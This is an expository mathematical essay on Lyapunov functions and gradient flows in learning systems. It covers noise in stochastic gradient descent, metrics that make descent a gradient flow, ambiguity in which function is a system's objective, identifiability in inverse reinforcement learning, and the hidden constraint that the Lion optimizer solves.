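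Noise can select any quadratic Lyapunov function of a linear system. Given V = ½xᵀPx with V' negative away from the origin, setting C = P⁻¹ in the equation and solving for D always gives a positive definite matrix, so noise with that D is possible. An objective inferred from how often a system visits each state would therefore reflect the noise as well as the forces.

### Noise in the training of networks

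Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, which makes training noisy. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, modelled this process as gradient flow plus noise, with a temperature equal to η divided by twice the batch size. They defined a potential Φ as minus the temperature times the logarithm of the stationary density. Under the assumptions of their model, they proved that Φ is the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

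Although the weights move at random, their probability distribution evolves deterministically and has its own Lyapunov function. In Chaudhari and Soatto's model, this function is the average of Φ minus the temperature times the entropy of the distribution. Training therefore minimizes a different function from the one whose gradient it uses. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image networks and found it far from even, with a rank of around 1 per cent of the number of weights. They also found slow periodic components in the weights after training had levelled off, which they interpreted as circulation around closed loops.

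A quadratic loss shows how different Φ can be from the loss. Suppose D equals H, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The stationary covariance is then the temperature times the identity, whatever H is, so Φ is half the squared distance from the minimum even if the loss is a hundred times steeper in one direction than in another. The motion also has no circulating part, because D∇Φ = Hx, which is exactly the gradient of the loss. This is a counterexample to Chaudhari and Soatto, who infer that uneven noise always adds a circulating part.

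Later papers keep the main idea but question the model. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kunin and colleagues for circulating currents and notes that training can get stuck along directions in which the loss is flat. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) studies networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights. It proves, under its assumptions, that the stationary distribution minimizes one of two free energies, depending on whether the length of the weight vector is fixed or controlled by weight decay. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) computes an effective loss for a two-valley model. Uneven noise lowers this effective loss near the flatter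 minimum and raises it near the sharper one.

These accounts share a weakness, which is their reliance on a stationary density. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) objects that such accounts often assume Gaussian noise and a stationary regime, and it starts from the discrete updates instead. Cohen and colleagues point out that the usual stochastic differential equations reduce to gradient flow when the batch is the whole dataset, so these equations cannot describe the edge of stability. Both objections apply to using Φ as a literal description of how a large network trains.

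One can also keep the loss as the Lyapunov function but weaken the requirement that it fall at every step. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) notes that the loss can rise because a batch was unrepresentative or because the step was too long, so it counts training as stable if the loss falls on average over the possible batches.

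### When the noise dies away

Many learning rules shrink their steps over time. In the standard form,

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + γₙ(f(xₙ) + ξₙ₊₁),

where ξₙ₊₁ is bounded noise with mean zero and the steps γₙ go to 0 but have an infinite sum, as 1/n does. A fixed stretch of time along the flow of x' = f(x) then takes more and more steps, and the noise in them averages out. With γₙ = 1/n, the total noise over any such stretch starting at step n has a variance of order 1/n. The path therefore follows the flow more and more closely over any fixed length of time, although small errors continue forever.

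These errors resemble the small jumps in Conley's chains. Michel Benaïm proved that if f is Lipschitz and the path stays bounded, then with probability 1 the set of states that the path keeps approaching is internally chain transitive. This means the set is compact and invariant, and chains with arbitrarily small jumps lead from each of its points to every other without leaving it. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) attributes the result to Benaïm's 1996 work, some of it with Morris Hirsch, and equivalently describes the set as one that is compact and invariant and contains no attractor smaller than itself.

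A Lyapunov function V narrows this down if it strictly decreases outside a compact invariant set Γ and its values on Γ contain no interval. Every internally chain transitive set then lies inside Γ, and V is constant on each such set. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) uses this result. Conley's complete Lyapunov functions meet both conditions by definition.

For stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps, V can be the loss and Γ the set of points where its gradient is zero. If the loss values on Γ contain no interval, which is true for sufficiently smooth losses, a bounded path eventually approaches only points in Γ, all with the same loss. This holds whether the noise is even or uneven. Steady noise can select a function that differs from the loss, but the difference disappears from the limit when the steps shrink to zero.

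The one-way flow θ' = 1 − cos θ on the circle has only two internally chain transitive sets, the resting point 0 and the whole circle. So when the noise dies away, Benaïm's theorem does not determine whether the state settles at 0 or the noise keeps pushing it past 0 and around the circle forever.

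## Is a system with a Lyapunov function following a gradient?

A claim that a system "descends" a function V can mean three different things:

- V falls along every trajectory, so ∇V · f < 0 wherever the system moves.
- The motion is steepest descent of V in ordinary distance, so f = −∇V.
- The motion is steepest descent of V in some metric, a rule for lengths and angles that may vary from state to state.

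The spiral sink lowers x² + y², but it does not follow the gradient of any function under the Euclidean metric. Under a suitable metric it does, as does every other system with a smooth V, at all states where ∇V · f < 0. We therefore learn little from calling a motion "steepest descent" unless we know the metric.

### Steepest descent depends on the metric

In the plane, if f = −∇V, then the x-velocity changes with y at the same rate as the y-velocity changes with x, because both rates equal −∂²V/∂x∂y. For the spiral sink these rates are −2 and 2, so no V satisfies f = −∇V.

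A metric assigns a symmetric positive definite matrix G(x) to each state x. A small step u from x then has squared length uᵀG(x)u, and ordinary distance is the case where G is the identity. The direction of steepest descent is the one that lowers V most among all steps of the same small length, so it depends on G. The motion that follows it, with the speed that the gradient sets, is

x' = −G⁻¹∇V.

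In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) explain this with a hiking map. A mountaineer can find the steepest route by drawing a curve at right angles to the contour lines, provided the map preserves angles. On a sheared map, the same procedure gives a different route, which still leads to the summit. We know which map is right because we can measure distances on the mountain, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two settings of a brain's synapses.

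Every motion of the form −G⁻¹∇V lowers V, since V' = −∇VᵀG⁻¹∇V and G⁻¹ is positive definite. The converse is less obvious.

### Fitting a metric to the motion

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved the converse in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. Suppose f is continuous, V is continuously differentiable, and ∇V · f < 0 wherever f is not zero. Then the motion is the steepest descent of V in some metric defined at all states except the equilibria.

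To construct it, take a state where the system is moving. V is falling there, so the velocity f crosses the level set of V instead of running along it. Any small step u therefore splits in exactly one way into a piece along the level set and a multiple of f. Now define the metric as follows:

- f is perpendicular to the level set.
- The squared length of f is −∇V · f, the rate at which V falls.
- Steps along the level set have whatever lengths we like, as long as these vary continuously with the state.

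The right angle makes f point in the direction of steepest descent, and the length gives it the correct speed. Many metrics work, because the metric along the level set can be chosen freely. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* shows that this construction produces all of them, and extends the theorem to many partial differential equations.

Converse theorems show that every attractor of a differential equation with a continuous right-hand side has a smooth Lyapunov function V. The motion is therefore a gradient flow of V, under a suitable metric, everywhere in the basin outside the attractor. If the attractor is a cycle, no metric makes the motion on the cycle a gradient flow of V, because V is at its minimum there, so ∇V is zero while the state keeps moving.

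### The metric of the spiral sink

Let E = (x² + y²)/2. At distance r from the origin, split each vector into an outward component and a circular one (anticlockwise). In these directions

∇E = (r, 0), f = (−r, 2r), and −∇E · f = r².

Take a small step (a, b). The multiple of f with the same outward component is (a, −2a), which leaves (0, 2a + b) along the circle. Since f has squared length r² in the new metric, the piece (a, −2a), which is −a/r times f, has squared length a². If we measure the piece along the circle in the ordinary way, the whole step has squared length

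a² + (2a + b)² = 5a² + 4ab + b².

The matrix of the metric is therefore G = [[5, 2], [2, 1]], written row by row. It gives

Gf = (−5r + 4r, −2r + 2r) = (−r, 0) = −∇E,

so f = −G⁻¹∇E, as required.

The steps (−1, 0) and (−1, 2), scaled down to be small, lower E equally fast. In this metric, the first step, straight towards the origin, has squared length 5, and the second, along the spiral, has squared length 1. The spiral is the steepest way down because we chose a metric that makes the direct step longer. If we replace the 2s in the system with 200s, the same construction gives the direct step a squared length of 40,001.

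The metric has no limit at the origin, because the outward and circular directions rotate as the state moves around it. On the positive x-axis, the outward direction is x, and the metric's matrix in x and y coordinates is [[5, 2], [2, 1]]. On the positive y-axis, the matrix is [[1, −2], [−2, 5]]. So a unit step in the x direction has squared length 5 at some states and 1 at others, even arbitrarily close to the origin.

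### Why no other choice repairs the origin

A different V or a different metric along the circles would not help. Bárta proves that if the linearization of f at an equilibrium is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, then no metric that is continuous at that equilibrium makes the system the gradient flow of a twice continuously differentiable V.

Near an equilibrium at 0, f(x) is close to Ax for a matrix A, and ∇V is close to Hx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V. If the metric had a positive definite limit G₀ at 0, then f = −G⁻¹∇V would imply

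A = −G₀⁻¹H.

G₀⁻¹ is symmetric and positive definite and H is symmetric, so their product has only real eigenvalues. But the spiral sink has eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, whose imaginary part gives the rate of circling.

A damped pendulum that overshoots the bottom as it settles has the same problem, because its eigenvalues there are also complex. A pendulum in thick oil sinks back without overshooting. It can have two different real eigenvalues, and then a continuous metric exists near the bottom for a suitable V.

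Real eigenvalues do not guarantee that a system is a gradient flow, because the product G₀⁻¹H also has a full set of eigenvectors. The system x' = −x + 4y, y' = −y has −1 as its only eigenvalue and just one line of eigenvectors, so it is not a gradient flow at the origin in any continuous metric either, although its trajectories never circle the origin.

Sometimes the metric fails only because of the choice of V. Surace and colleagues give the example x' = −x with V = x⁴. The metric here has to be V's derivative divided by x, which is 4x². This is zero at the origin, so it is not a metric there. With V = x²/2, the metric is 1 everywhere.

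If A and H are both invertible, the only candidate for the metric at the equilibrium is −HA⁻¹, though the metric can vary elsewhere. Bílý's *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (2014), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University, gives conditions for the metric to extend continuously to the equilibrium. The candidate must be symmetric and positive definite, and the starting metric along the level sets must agree with it at the equilibrium. For the spiral sink with V = E, the candidate is [[0.2, −0.4], [0.4, 0.2]], which is not symmetric.

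The extended metric is continuous but generally not differentiable, even when f and V are smooth. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of Gradient Flows for a Given Functional*, construct a smooth metric under the same condition on −HA⁻¹. They assume that f and ∇V equal their power series near the equilibrium, and solve for the metric's power series one order at a time.

### A case where the gradient claim has content

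Brooks and Maas also discuss Markov chains, where the condition at the equilibrium separates two real kinds of system. Consider a chain in continuous time on finitely many states, in which every state can eventually reach every other. The probabilities μ of being in each state converge to a stationary distribution π, and the relative entropy

Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/π(x))

falls along the way. Earlier work showed that this motion is a gradient flow of relative entropy, in some metric on the space of distributions, if the chain is reversible. Reversible means that, in the stationary state, moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. Dietert proved that only reversible chains have this property.

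A Markov chain that cycles through three states in one direction, at rate 1, is not reversible. Its probabilities spiral into the uniform distribution, with eigenvalues −1.5 ± 0.87i. Relative entropy falls along the way, and a metric can be fitted that makes the flow its gradient descent everywhere except at the uniform distribution, where no such metric exists. The claim can fail here because the function is fixed in advance and the metric has to include the end point.

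### Keeping the circulation visible

McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, use a weaker form that avoids the trouble at the origin. They write

x' = L(x)∇V(x),

where L is negative definite, meaning uᵀLu < 0 for every nonzero u, but need not be symmetric. For the spiral sink with V = E, L is the constant matrix [[−1, −2], [2, −1]]. Its symmetric part, minus the identity, produces the descent. The antisymmetric part, [[0, −2], [2, 0]], produces the circling. A metric mixes the two, while this form keeps them apart.

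It also covers functions that momentarily stop falling, as the energy of a damped pendulum does at the end of each swing. At that instant the state is still changing but the energy is not, so no metric can make the motion a gradient flow of energy. L can still be negative semidefinite (uᵀLu ≤ 0). If V never changes, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, L can be antisymmetric.

McLachlan and colleagues wanted simulations in which V falls as it does in the original system. For the spiral sink, one of their methods evaluates ∇E at the midpoint m of the current and next states. A step of size h then changes E by exactly h mᵀLm = −h|m|², so E falls however large h is. At h = 0.5, simply adding h times the velocity fails to reduce E, but the midpoint method reduces the squared distance from the equilibrium to about 45 per cent of its previous value.

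*Constructive Proof of Global Lyapunov Function as Potential Function* (2010) interprets a similar split physically, as friction and a magnetic force acting on a massless charged particle whose potential energy is the Lyapunov function. The spiral sink corresponds to such a particle in a round bowl, with a magnetic force twice as strong as the friction. Only the equations are equivalent, so a system that obeys them need not have this physical form.

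### Learning rules as natural gradient descent

A learning rule changes the weights w of a network, or the synapses of a brain, at a velocity g(w). Natural gradient descent is a rule of the form g = −G⁻¹∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss and G is a metric. Some writers reserve the name for particular metrics, such as one that measures how easily data could distinguish two probability distributions. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) allows any metric and shows that a wide class of loss-reducing rules then has this form.

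Write y = −∇ℓ. If the loss is falling, y · g > 0, and one suitable metric is

G = yyᵀ/(y · g) + u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁ᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions at right angles to g in the ordinary sense. Applied to g, all the terms with uᵢ vanish and the first gives y, so Gg = −∇ℓ. Shoji and colleagues prove that every suitable metric has this form for some choice of the uᵢ.

They also find the metric that distorts ordinary distance least. For the spiral sink with E as the loss, it is [[1.8, 0.4], [0.4, 0.2]] in the outward and circular directions. The squared length of a unit step varies with its direction by a factor of about 18 in this metric, compared with 34 for [[5, 2], [2, 1]]. In general the smallest possible factor is

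(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|),

where ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient. With 200s in place of the 2s it is about 160,000. This factor is a useful by-product, because it measures how far a rule departs from ordinary gradient descent.

The loss need not fall all the time. If it is always lower a fixed time m later, its average over the next m units of time falls continuously, at the rate (ℓ now − ℓ after m)/m. Shoji and colleagues use this average as the loss. The calculation is the same as for Massera's integral cut off at a finite time. The average depends on the learning rule as well as the task, because it is taken along the path the rule will follow.

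For rules that move in discrete steps, the result holds only if the steps are small enough or the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). For random rules, it applies to the average update and again requires small steps.

In one experiment, Shoji and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits using feedback alignment. This method sends error signals back through fixed random connections, whereas backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, uses the network's own weights. The loss sometimes rose from one step to the next but fell on average, and they computed the metric that relates these updates to those of backpropagation. They conclude that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, and conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a loss overall is natural gradient descent for some loss and metric.

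The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a metric exists for any mechanism that reduces the loss. The interesting part of feedback alignment is that random connections reduce the loss at all.

### What the rewriting explains

The formula for G contains g, so we have to know the update before we can compute the metric that supposedly produces it. For example, suppose there is a single weight, y is 3 and the weight moves at speed 6. The metric is then 3/6 = 0.5, and natural gradient descent predicts a speed of 3/0.5 = 6, which is the speed we used to compute the metric.

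Surace and colleagues warned in 2018 that the freedom to choose the metric weakens gradient theories of the brain. A metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions. For 1,000 synapses, this means using 500,500 functions to explain a motion with only 1,000 components.

Using ordinary distance by default does not avoid the problem, because ordinary distance depends on the choice of coordinates. Surace and colleagues take the cost (x − 1)² with x > 0 and start at x = 2. After 0.25 units of time at learning rate 1, gradient descent in x brings x to about 1.61, while gradient descent in the coordinate √x brings x to about 1.07.

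Changing the metric has also changed the predicted dynamics in published work. A 2007 rule for how a neuron adjusts two parameters of its response used ordinary distance. A 2013 study kept the same cost but used a metric based on how distinguishable probability distributions are.

Surace and colleagues prefer to choose the metric on independent grounds and then check whether the motion fits. For instance, equal distances could represent equal amounts of metabolic energy. They note that, for one model of how a synapse releases its transmitter, the available data fit ordinary distance but probably could not rule out a metabolic metric. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) uses a standard metric on probabilities, known from evolutionary game theory, instead of fitting one to the learning rule. But the same rule is also noisy gradient descent on a different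 loss in ordinary distance.

If the loss is open as well, there is still more freedom. Mangesius and Delvenne (2014), in *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, study agents that move towards their neighbours' values, with equal influence in both directions. They write this one motion as steepest descent of many different functions, each with its own metric. (Which of them, if any, deserves to be called the objective is a separate question.)

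The rewriting is still useful as mathematics. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová used theirs to prove a new convergence result, and Brooks and Maas point out that gradient flows can be studied with powerful techniques. It also gives different learning rules a common notation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows how one update formula yields familiar rules when the metric and loss change. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) also covers natural selection, by adding a "bias" term for momentum and similar effects. These formulas are general because so many of their parts can be adjusted, so we learn little about a rule from the fact that it fits one of them.

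A gradient explanation can be more informative if we fix its assumptions first. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) derives the best learning rule from a stated objective and metric. When an outside force on the weights depends on their current values, the best rule may not be a gradient rule.

One practical way to test whether a rule follows a gradient is to change the loss. If the rule computes −G⁻¹∇ℓ with a known G, we can predict its updates for a new loss before running it. Ordinary training by gradient descent passes this test, because the program computes the gradient of whatever loss the programmer supplies. If we instead fit the metric G to the updates afterwards, we cannot predict the updates for a new loss, because we would need those updates to compute the new G. We cannot run the test on the spiral sink, because its equations contain no separate loss to change.

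## Which of a system's many Lyapunov functions is its objective?

Every attractor has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and two of them can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders. The system's motion determines only part of the ranking, so we need other information to single out one function as the system's objective. People who infer goals from behaviour have a similar problem and have worked out which kinds of extra information help.

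### Opposite rankings

For the spiral sink, the Lyapunov equation gives a different function for each choice of Q. Taking Q = diag(1, 11), the diagonal matrix with those two entries, gives

V₁ = 2.5x² + 2xy + 3.5y², with V₁' = −(x² + 11y²),

and Q = diag(11, 1) gives

V₂ = 3.5x² − 2xy + 2.5y², with V₂' = −(11x² + y²).

Both V₁ and V₂ fall along every trajectory. But V₁ is 2.5 at (1, 0) and 3.5 at (0, 1), while V₂ is 3.5 at (1, 0) and 2.5 at (0, 1). So (1, 0) is the better state if V₁ is the objective, and (0, 1) is better if V₂ is the objective. Their sum, 6(x² + y²), is also a Lyapunov function, and it gives the two states the same value.

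Any sum of Lyapunov functions with positive weights is a Lyapunov function. So is any increasing rescaling of a Lyapunov function V, such as V³, though rescaling leaves the ranking of states unchanged. A third, more powerful operation is to shift V so that it is 0 on the attractor, then multiply it by a bounded, positive, continuous function that is constant along each trajectory. The product still falls along every trajectory.

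In polar coordinates the spiral sink is r' = −r, θ' = 2, so θ + 2 ln r never changes along a trajectory. The function

V = r²e^(5 cos(θ + 2 ln(10r)))

therefore satisfies V' = −2V, just as r² does. It is about 1.5 at (0.1, 0) and about 0.8 at (10, 0), so it ranks the first state as worse although that state is a hundred times closer to the origin. The price is some smoothness, because the second derivatives of V have no limit at the origin.

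The same trick works for any attractor of a flow. Outside the attractor, every trajectory in the basin crosses a low enough level set of V exactly once, and we can choose the multiplier freely on that level set as long as it is positive and continuous. For any two states on different trajectories, some Lyapunov function is higher at the first and another is higher at the second. (Steady noise can select one function, but the selection then depends on the noise.)

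### Choosing the rate of decrease

We can also pick V by choosing how fast it falls. Giesl, Hamzi and colleagues (2016), in *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data*, state a theorem of Bhatia's for an equilibrium that trajectories approach exponentially fast. For any smooth rate p(x) that is 0 at the equilibrium and bounded below by an increasing function of the distance from it, there is a V with V' = −p on the whole basin, and this V is unique up to an added constant. It is Massera's integral with p as the running cost (the cost per unit of time), so choosing a Lyapunov function amounts to choosing p. For the spiral sink, p = 2r² gives r² and p = x² + 11y² gives V₁, and the same motion lowers the remaining total of both running costs.

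V can fall at a constant rate away from the equilibrium, but not all the way to it, because a trajectory takes infinitely long to arrive and V would fall to minus infinity. On the spiral sink, for example, ln r falls at rate 1, and so does ln r plus any smooth 2π-periodic function of θ + 2 ln r.

*Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* proves a similar result for systems with several attractors, cycles or chaos. For any compact set K that contains no chain recurrent states, and any smooth negative function g defined near K, there is a complete Lyapunov function whose derivative along trajectories equals g throughout K. The proof starts with a complete Lyapunov function that falls steeply. It covers K with finitely many tubes of trajectories and adjusts the function one tube at a time so that its derivative there is −1. Because the original function falls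 faster than this, the adjusted function can rejoin it further along the tube. Changing the speed of the motion, but not its paths, then changes the derivative from −1 to g.

### Choosing the coordinates

Even the shape of V depends on the coordinates we use for the states. In *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth (1999) show that if a smooth V grows without limit and has no flat points except its minimum, then in every dimension except 4 and 5 a change of coordinates turns V into the squared distance from the equilibrium. The change of coordinates is smooth except at the equilibrium.

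They also show that, in suitable coordinates, the distance from any globally stable equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Many systems can even take the exact form y' = −y. For the spiral sink, rotating each state by the angle 2 ln r does this by straightening the spirals into lines to the origin. But x' = −x³ cannot take this form, because its trajectories, followed backwards, reach infinity in finite time, whereas those of y' = −y extend backwards forever.

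Systems that look quite different can therefore be the same system in different coordinates. An objective such as "low pressure matters more than low temperature" refers to particular coordinates. Those coordinates may have a clear physical meaning, but only because we know what the variables measure.

The candidate objectives of a single system do not fall into separate kinds. The blend (1 − s)V₁ + sV₂ is a Lyapunov function for every s between 0 and 1, and the ranking of (1, 0) and (0, 1) flips as s passes ½. In *Differential Topology of the Spaces of Asymptotically Stable Vector Fields*, Kvalheim (2025) studies the Lyapunov functions of all systems with a single globally stable equilibrium together. Blending can fail in this larger set, because a blend of two functions from different systems can have extra flat points. Kvalheim proves that, outside dimensions 4 and 5, any of these functions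 can still be deformed continuously into any other without creating extra flat points. A proof for dimension 5 would imply the smooth Poincaré conjecture in dimension 4.

### What the motion does settle

All Lyapunov functions of an attractor are lowest on the attractor and rank the states along any one trajectory in the same order. The system's dynamics also determine the basin of attraction, and therefore where such a function can exist.

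On a compact space, the motion also partly determines how a complete Lyapunov function V orders the chain components. If chains with arbitrarily small jumps lead from one component to another, V is higher on the first, because chains with small enough jumps cannot leave a trapping region. If no such chains lead either way, V can be higher on either component, as with the two attractors of x' = x − x³.

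A system's Lyapunov functions may have little in common. Suppose a thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees, with the temperature T following T' = −(T − 20). Every Lyapunov function is higher at 30 degrees than at 25, and higher at 10 than at 15. But we can use (T − 20)² above 20 degrees and any positive multiple of it below, so we can't tell from the motion whether 15 degrees is worse than 25.

### Costs inferred from control

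The observer learns more about a system's objective if the system had alternatives and chose the best one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea of inferring an objective from such choices to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller reveals the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimizes.

Take a cart at position x with velocity v, so x' = v, and let a controller push it with acceleration u, so v' = u. Suppose we observe the rule u = −x − 2v. Standard control theory shows that this rule minimizes the integral of

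x² + 2v² + u²

over all future time. It also minimizes the integral of x² + xv + 2v² + u². The extra term xv is the rate of change of x²/2, so if the cart ends up at 0, its integral is −x²/2 evaluated at the starting position, whatever the controller does in between. The rule reveals the weights on x² and v² relative to u², but not the weight on xv.

The claim that a controller minimizes a cost of this kind can be false, unlike the claim that a system has a Lyapunov function. For example, the rule u = −x − v also brings the cart to rest at 0, but by the same equations it is optimal only if the weight on v² is −1, which means the cost rewards speed. The rule therefore doesn't minimize any cost of this form with nonnegative weights on x² and v², even if the cost includes an xv term.

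### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the corresponding problem for reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, receives a reward at each step, and discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to recover the reward function from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed a convention that gives a single answer, which is to choose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

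Cao and colleagues determine exactly what is missing when the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes every action. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ sets how random the choices are. For a given policy π, choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes π the agent's policy and v its long-run value:

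f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where E[v(s')] is the expected value of v at the next state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other n are free.

If an agent has only one action in each state, its policy gives no information about its objective. An equation x' = f(x) is like such an agent, which is why any positive running cost fits its motion.

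Consider an agent that can stay in its room or move to the other one, and that we see tossing a fair coin at every step. It may care about nothing. But with γ = 0.9, the following rewards lead to the same coin tosses:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| In room 1 | 0 | −9 |
| In room 2 | 1 | 10 |

The agent loses 9 now by moving to room 2, but being there is worth 10 more from the next step on. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the agent is indifferent.

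If we could watch the same agent with γ = 0.5, we could tell the two explanations apart. An agent that cares about nothing would still choose by tossing a coin, whereas one with the rewards in the table and λ = 1 would choose room 1 about 98 per cent of the time, from either room. Cao and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, seeing the agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two environments.

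Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how we will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares many kinds of data in this way. If we only want an optimal policy for the same environment, the ambiguity left by watching an optimal agent is harmless. We can learn more by asking a person which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones, provided that we know the form of the noise, because we can infer how close the two options are in value from how often people make mistakes.

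An ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the reward depends on which one occurs. Adding 100 to the reward for A and subtracting 100 from the reward for B does not change the agent's behaviour. In a new environment where the action always leads to A, the same adjustment raises the action's value by 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their result relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

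Some later work has a weaker goal than recovering the true reward. The 2026 review of dynamic discrete choice reports a proof that data from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one without fully determining the reward. In games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves how the players respond to each other. These goals are easier to reach, but the resulting reward is only a tool for predicting or reproducing behaviour and may not be what the players care about.

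### When the agent may be irrational

All these results assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into actions. People make systematic mistakes that we do not fully understand. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. If nothing constrains the planner, any reward fits any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Watching the agent in more environments need not help, since the planner can account for its behaviour there too.

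A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations are then among the simplest:

- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner greedily maximizes it.
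- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner greedily minimizes it.

Each explanation is only a few instructions longer than the policy itself, and any explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost no length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of someone's preferences from its opposite. By the same reasoning, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl could be described as trying to get as high as possible and making the wrong move every time.

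The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. The conclusion also requires the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. A sensible explanation must specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. These points make the conclusion plausible, although a short theory of human error would undermine it.

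Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They regard *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, an anonymous 2019 submission, as a promising first attempt. Its method learns the planner from data and assumes either that the agent is close to rational or that its reward is already known in some tasks. Either assumption can exclude the reversed reward, and neither comes from the behaviour alone.

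Knowing how the agent departs from the standard model does not always remove the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose way of discounting the future can make them change their minds over time. Two rewards can produce the same behaviour in such an agent but lead to different actions in one that discounts consistently. Someone helping the agent act more consistently would therefore not know which actions to recommend. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, also warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs or constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it or may think it is closed.

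### A hidden objective in the Lion optimizer

The best case for recovering an objective from a Lyapunov function comes from machine learning. In 2023 a computer search through possible training programs found Lion, a rule for adjusting the weights of a neural network. In the equations below, x is a weight, f the loss, m a running average of recent negative gradients (the momentum) and η the step size:

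m⁺ = β₂m − (1 − β₂)∇f(x),

x⁺ = x + η(sign(β₁m − (1 − β₁)∇f(x)) − λx).

Each weight moves by a fixed amount, up or down depending only on the sign of a mixture of the momentum and the current gradient. It also shrinks slightly in proportion to its size (weight decay). The search rewarded good results, and nobody had designed the rule to solve a particular mathematical problem. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, Liu recalls that his team did not at first believe the algorithm was right and tried hard to find variants with a better theoretical basis.

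Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*, then showed that Lion minimizes the loss subject to a constraint that appears nowhere in the program: every weight must lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. If a weight is outside this range, the decay term λx is larger than the sign term, which is at most 1 in size, so the weight moves back towards the range. Once all the weights are inside, the continuous-time version of Lion lowers

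H(x, m) = f(x) + c(Σ|mᵢ| − λΣxᵢmᵢ),

where c is a positive constant. The bracket cannot be negative, because |λxᵢ| ≤ 1, and it is 0 when m = 0. For given weights, the lowest possible value of H is therefore the loss itself. The actual algorithm moves in steps, and for small steps H falls up to a small error.

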